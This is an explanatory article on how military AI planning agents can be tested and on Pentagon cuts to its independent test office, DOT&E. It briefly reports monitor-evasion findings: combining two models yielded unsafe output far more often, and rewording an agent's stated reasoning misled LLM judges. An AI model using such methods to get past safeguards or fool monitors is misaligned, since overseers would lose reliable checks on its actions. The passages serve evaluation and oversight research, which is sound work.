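The agent's choice of sources can make results hard to interpret even during the test. Suppose experts accept 95 of 100 plans for clear weather and 85 of 100 for cloudy weather, but in cloudy weather the agent consulted day-old radar images instead of photographs. The testers cannot tell whether the weather or the old images made the plans worse unless they logged what the agent consulted and rerun the cloudy problems with fresh images. After the test, the headquarters may connect a sixth source that appeared in none of the trials, and the agent may come to use it more than the others.

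In the third week, an officer adds a helper that plans electronic jamming and has passed its own tests. The strike helper schedules an attack for 10:00. To save trucks, the supply helper schedules the jamming aircraft's fuel delivery for noon, and the jamming helper plans around that delivery. Each plan makes sense alone, but together they put the attack two hours before the jamming that should protect it. Human planners would probably have caught this when they talked to each other, but the agent has replaced that conversation. Three helpers form three pairs that could clash this way, four form six, and ten form 45.

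Enemies can also exploit combinations of models. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

After a month, the 90 percent figure is still accurate for an agent with five sources, three helpers and no memory, but the agent at the headquarters no longer fits that description.

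### What testers can still claim

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that tests might support as methods mature, rather than concluding that agents are untestable. The headquarters could start by claiming much less, for example that the agent drafts supply and strike options from five specified sources, with three specified helpers, for up to seven days after its memory was last cleared. Testers could sample that mission envelope properly, as long as some trials begin with several days of accumulated memory. The idea of a mission envelope comes from makers of driverless cars, who declare the roads, weather and speeds that a car is designed for. Such limits are harder to set for a war, because the enemy is trying to create conditions outside them.

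Testers can also judge the whole sequence of steps. An agent that ignores the forecast but happens to pick a radar-guided weapon will still produce a good plan for a cloudy day, and reading the steps shows that the plan was lucky. But 200 plans of 50 steps each would give reviewers 10,000 steps to read. Some developers have a second language model judge the steps instead, but its verdicts can change when somebody rewords the scoring instructions. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions can also raise the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use them to sort cases for human attention but not to certify a system.

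A separate program can enforce some limits by checking each action before the agent takes it. It could reject every plan that sends an infrared weapon against a target under cloud, however the agent arrived at the plan. This check needs an accurate forecast, and somebody has to think of the rule first. A rule that rejects any plan contrary to the commander's intent is much harder to write.

Testers can also usefully state how much the agent's results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose they run 40 problems ten times each, and experts accept 320 of the 400 plans. The agent may have solved 32 problems every time and the other eight never, or it may have solved every problem eight times in ten. In the first case, staff need to know what the eight failed problems have in common, and running the agent again won't help. In the second, comparing several runs would expose many of the errors. Without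 knowing how much results normally vary, nobody can tell whether a later difference reflects a real change. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the differences between runs.

Finally, the evidence can have an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing it. The planning agent's evidence might lapse after seven days of memory, or as soon as anyone adds a source, a helper or a new model. The model alone could change often, since the Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of their release. Each easy swap of the kind Ohlund praised would also require another review of the evidence for the whole assembly.

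Test evidence can also expire because the agent's behaviour changes. The headquarters could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and give both versions the same problems. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 8 problems out of 100, while the working agent disagrees with the frozen copy on 30. Something has probably changed, and the old evidence should lapse until somebody finds out what. The working agent may have improved, so disagreement is only a reason to investigate. Meanwhile, the staff can use the frozen copy, at least for missions like those in the test. For Richard and colleagues, the main unresolved question is how large a change should force a new test.

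### What the review leaves open

Richard and colleagues ran no new experiments. They inferred from documents, and from about a dozen interviews with people they knew, that agents would be hard to test with existing methods. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and many of the proposed remedies are recent research that nobody has tried in a military headquarters. How badly the assumptions fail also depends on the agent's design. A planning agent with no lasting memory and a fixed set of sources and helpers would satisfy several of them. Testers can therefore use the review to decide what to ask about Agent Network, but not to predict how well it would perform.

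It also leaves out human supervision, although the Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network depend on commanders making the decisions. Richard and colleagues explain that judging supervision requires experiments on people, which their documents did not cover, and a stable measure of the agent's performance to compare with how much people rely on it. They warn that a high approval rate can't show that officers are still checking recommendations, because officers approve more of them both when an agent gets better and when approval becomes a habit.

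### Whether fit matters more than reliability

Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that a model's reliability is often the wrong thing to measure. Reliability is a suitable measure for a vehicle recogniser, because someone can in principle check whether the vehicle was there. Plans are harder to judge, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on bad reasoning. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. The position of the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, while the enemy commander's response to a future attack is a mystery.

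Pfaff would therefore assess how well the people and the machine together fit their surroundings. Commanders would ask in every decision cycle whether the people and machine notice what matters and present it clearly, produce plausible explanations that help someone decide what to do, and revise those explanations when events contradict them. The Air Force seems to be moving in a similar direction, since Ohlund said of the latest DASH round that future problems would include some with "no perfect answer".

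Pfaff is right that a plan's outcome is poor evidence of its quality, and that testers should examine the people and the machine together. But most plans for mysterious situations also contain many puzzles, which are questions that have answers, such as whether an infrared seeker can detect targets through cloud or whether an aircraft has enough fuel to get home. The software in the second DASH experiment failed on a question of this kind, and ordinary reliability tests can find such failures before anyone's life depends on the plan.

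Fit is also much harder to measure. Pfaff describes what good fit involves but offers no scale for it and no trial in which staffs with better fit made better decisions. Without either, a commander who feels that the staff and its software are working well together may be trusting them blindly. Learning from feedback during operations is also risky. Pfaff remarks that predators need only catch enough of their prey to survive. A staff's mistakes are more serious, because choosing the wrong building may kill the people inside.

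Pfaff also cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Tool B in the earlier example shows how a more accurate tool could do more harm, but finding out whether it does requires a test with real users.

Testers could, in principle, run a trial of fit. Ten staffs, five with the agent and five without, could plan against an opponent who is free to do anything, then swap for a second campaign. Some of the agents would start with weeks of accumulated memory. Experts would rate the plans on what each staff knew at the time, without being told which plans had involved the agent. The trial might take months, and by then the agent in the field could have a new model and two more helpers.

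## The shrinking of the Pentagon's independent test office

A trial that takes months needs testers whom a programme's managers cannot hurry. For major American weapons, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) fills that role. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the office's civilian posts in May 2025. Within eight months, he had also told the Pentagon to adopt new AI models much faster.

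### What the office does

The armed services run most of their own tests, and DOT&E judges whether those tests are good enough and what the results mean. Its staff approve the test plans, observe the tests, and report directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether each system works under combat conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 87 approved test plans and 43 published reports for the fiscal year ending in September 2025.

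Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. A service buying a weapon has a budget and a schedule to defend, so lawmakers wanted an outside judge. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to an August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Officials told CNN, in a report carried by the local broadcaster KTVZ, that the director cannot stop a programme. The office can therefore influence decisions only if people read its findings.

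The office describes its task as identifying where in the operational envelope a system performs well and where it has deficiencies. In February 2025, for example, it reported findings for all three parts of a test record on the billing software in the military's electronic health records. Staff could register patients and document their care, but the billing process as a whole did not work. Testers could not collect data on dental claims because users were still waiting for instructions on how to process them.

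From fiscal 2016 to 2024, DOT&E judged 89 of the 167 systems that had reached an operational test to be operationally effective. A commander who assumed that any system at that stage worked would have been at least partly wrong almost half the time.

### Fewer people and a shorter list

Hegseth ordered the cuts in a memo on 27 May 2025. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The land warfare group fell from 19 to four and the air warfare group from 14 to four. The total rose to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and was still 45 in January 2026.

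A defence official described the cut as a little over half. That sounds much smaller than GAO's figure, but the official counted people, while GAO counted authorised civilian posts, some of which were vacant. The office had 94 staff, 12 of them military, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The memo allowed for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, 46 people in total, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports.

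The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programmes. In other cases, the office decided that a programme no longer needed its oversight. It dropped a chemical-agent detector in July 2025 on the grounds that development had stabilised, although the programme had not finished retesting its upgraded hardware and software.

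The workload per person has still grown. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and almost four once the total had recovered to 45. These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative. But the action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They were especially short of expertise in electronic warfare.

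Other changes made the remaining staff less effective. Hegseth ended the office's support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, and for about two months action officers could not use the institute's central store of test data. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they handled classified material. The office's senior deputies had ranked roughly equal to two-star generals, which helped when they had to give a service bad news. More junior officials took over those roles on top of their own jobs.

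The annual report shows one direct effect. In August 2025, a Pentagon test organisation assessed the cyber security of the department's cloud-based office software. DOT&E could not observe the assessment "due to staffing shortages", so the independent office had to wait for the testers' own account.

GAO warned that the loss of staff and expertise makes it more likely that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Troops may first learn of such faults in combat. However, GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed.

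The gap is widest for programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law that defines the office's duties does not mention the fast track, and Hegseth had told the office to drop work that the law did not require. Action officers fear that the services will use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding these programmes to the law.

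Congress has also pushed back through the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. Lawmakers also directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it missed that deadline and had still not submitted the report in May 2026.

### Taking the reports offline

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a common access card, the Pentagon's identity card for its personnel. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing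 reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The concern is reasonable. A single page about an unreliable radar may be harmless, while an enemy could use software to combine hundreds of such pages and find weaknesses that several weapons share. But foreign governments have had years to download the old reports. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found on 17 August that the files were still at their old web addresses, and it has since posted its own copies. Hiding the old reports therefore protects very little, though withholding future ones might protect more.

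If the director's annual report is classified or restricted, the law already requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version as well. POGO argues that a second statute requires the Pentagon to publish it. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions about the office by 26 August.

Earlier administrations also limited access. The Pentagon kept the report off its website for some years after 2001, although reporters and the public could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005 and wanted the reports back online, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, officials put less detail in the public version than in the one for lawmakers, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes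 Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. The 2026 removal went further because it covered the whole online collection. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blocked publication of GAO's yearly study of the F-35 fighter that same month.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the strategy left how to do this to future guidance.

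The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But most of the detailed instructions for testing AI, including the 2024 manual and the guidebooks, are the Pentagon's own policy, so in principle the board could excuse a programme from keeping an independent test set or filling in a model card. Having this power does not mean the board has used it to cancel an AI test.

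On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't name an office to provide this assurance or direct money to the work, while it repeats the demand for new models within a month.

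Testers could meet a 30-day deadline for a simple tool, or for a new version that they can run through an existing automatic test. The deadline is much harder to meet when they need to watch real staff use the model. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every two months, there would be 48 to test a year. If a test with users took one team 45 days, six teams working without a break could just about keep up. Even then, if the Pentagon adopted every model on day 30, staff would use each one for 15 days before its test finished.

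The Pentagon's responsible AI division, whose tasks include building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports this in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, drawing on a second watchdog study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to GAO, the department had reported 378 uses of AI by that February. The services and agencies do most of the work of testing them, but three people can give them only limited help. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing problem and define who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI.

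### The argument over speed

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own test teams, so an extra review can repeat their work and delay equipment that troops need. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

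The stronger part of the Pentagon's case is that delay can kill people too. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A new weapon system takes about 12 years on average to deliver its first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026. Until it arrives, troops have to fight with whatever it was meant to replace. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the new policy, say many of the barriers to AI were "long overdue for removal".

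Suppose a new warning system would save two lives a month and a thorough test takes six months. During the wait, 12 people whom the system could have saved would die. If there is a 10 percent chance that the system has a hidden fault that would kill 50 people, and the test would certainly find it, the test saves five lives on average, so fielding the system at once is better. If the chance is 40 percent, the test saves 20 lives on average, so waiting is better. Hegseth's argument is sound only in the first case. It is hard to know which case applies, and the results of past independent tests are one of the few guides to how often new systems have serious faults.

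A saving of $300 million is 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027, and Warren and Norcross have asked for the analysis behind the $300 million figure. The office would duplicate other work and waste money if it always agreed with the services' testers. Its defenders told CNN that it is the only independent auditor of equipment across all the services. In fiscal 2025, it judged testing inadequate or only partly adequate in ten of 26 evaluations, for reasons such as unrealistic conditions and too little data. Those judgements are useful to a commander even when the service's own testers were competent and honest.

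Critics also dispute that testing is the reason weapons programmes are slow. Programmes do cite problems found in testing as a cause of delay, as GAO notes in an earlier study from December 2025, but cancelling the test would leave the problem in the weapon. In that study, GAO made 13 recommendations for faster testing, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, but had not yet addressed any of the 13, according to the August letter.

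DOT&E's leaders have accepted part of the case for speed. In the annual report, they promise to use data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use by troops, so that the final operational test has less to establish. This could save months without losing evidence. The office would also rely more on data from companies that want to sell the system, so it would be more important to have enough independent staff to check those data.

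Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing AI into use can defeat the purpose. If nobody has identified how a model fails, they write, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. They also warn that operators may trust the models too much, a problem known as automation bias, because the models give articulate answers with precise coordinates. In either case, the Pentagon would have adopted the model on time, but its staff would have no sound basis for deciding when to use it.

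### What has become worse for AI

These changes could affect whether anyone tests an AI system, whether the tester is independent, and whether users see the results. The evidence for each effect is different.

Neither GAO study compares the number or quality of AI tests before and after the changes, so they do not show that the Pentagon tests AI less than before. For weapons in general, DOT&E judged 62 percent of the testing it evaluated in fiscal 2025 to be adequate, close to the average for the previous nine years. That figure offers limited reassurance, because the cuts came only four months before the fiscal year ended and DOT&E itself had been cut. The 30-day rule and the board's power to waive tests give programmes a reason and a means to test less. Their effect would show up in later figures, if the Pentagon publishes them.

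Independent oversight has clearly weakened, including oversight of some AI. The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, the autonomous drones that Frank Kendall supported after the X-62A flights, were still on the oversight list in September 2025, but the office had far fewer people to assess them. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In its annual report, the office says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics. It also says it plans to study the gaps left by recent cuts to the testing workforce.

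All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The office's criteria for oversight include systems that provide a critical capability or attract strong interest from Congress, but the September 2025 list does not name Maven. An independent test with outdated records planted among sound ones might have exposed the weakness behind the Minab strike. However, the 2025 cuts could explain the lack of such a test only if Maven had been on the earlier, longer list.

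The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, cannot fully replace an independent evaluator, because it is responsible both for getting AI adopted and for overseeing its responsible use. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary, which puts it further from the top of the department. Three of its ten posts were filled at a single count, which shows a shortage but not whether it has grown.

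The public can now see less of what the office oversees. An earlier version of DOT&E's *Publications* page shows that in May 2026 the office still offered an oversight list approved for public release. The next list, dated 2 July, requires an access card, according to DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026). The Pentagon had announced Agent Network a week before 2 July, so outsiders cannot check whether the independent office is overseeing it.

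Soldiers and commanders with access cards can still open the reports, so the removal does not show that users know less about their AI than before. But the findings may not reach them in a useful form. The independent office existed in 2003, yet the Patriot crews went to Iraq without knowing what testers had found.
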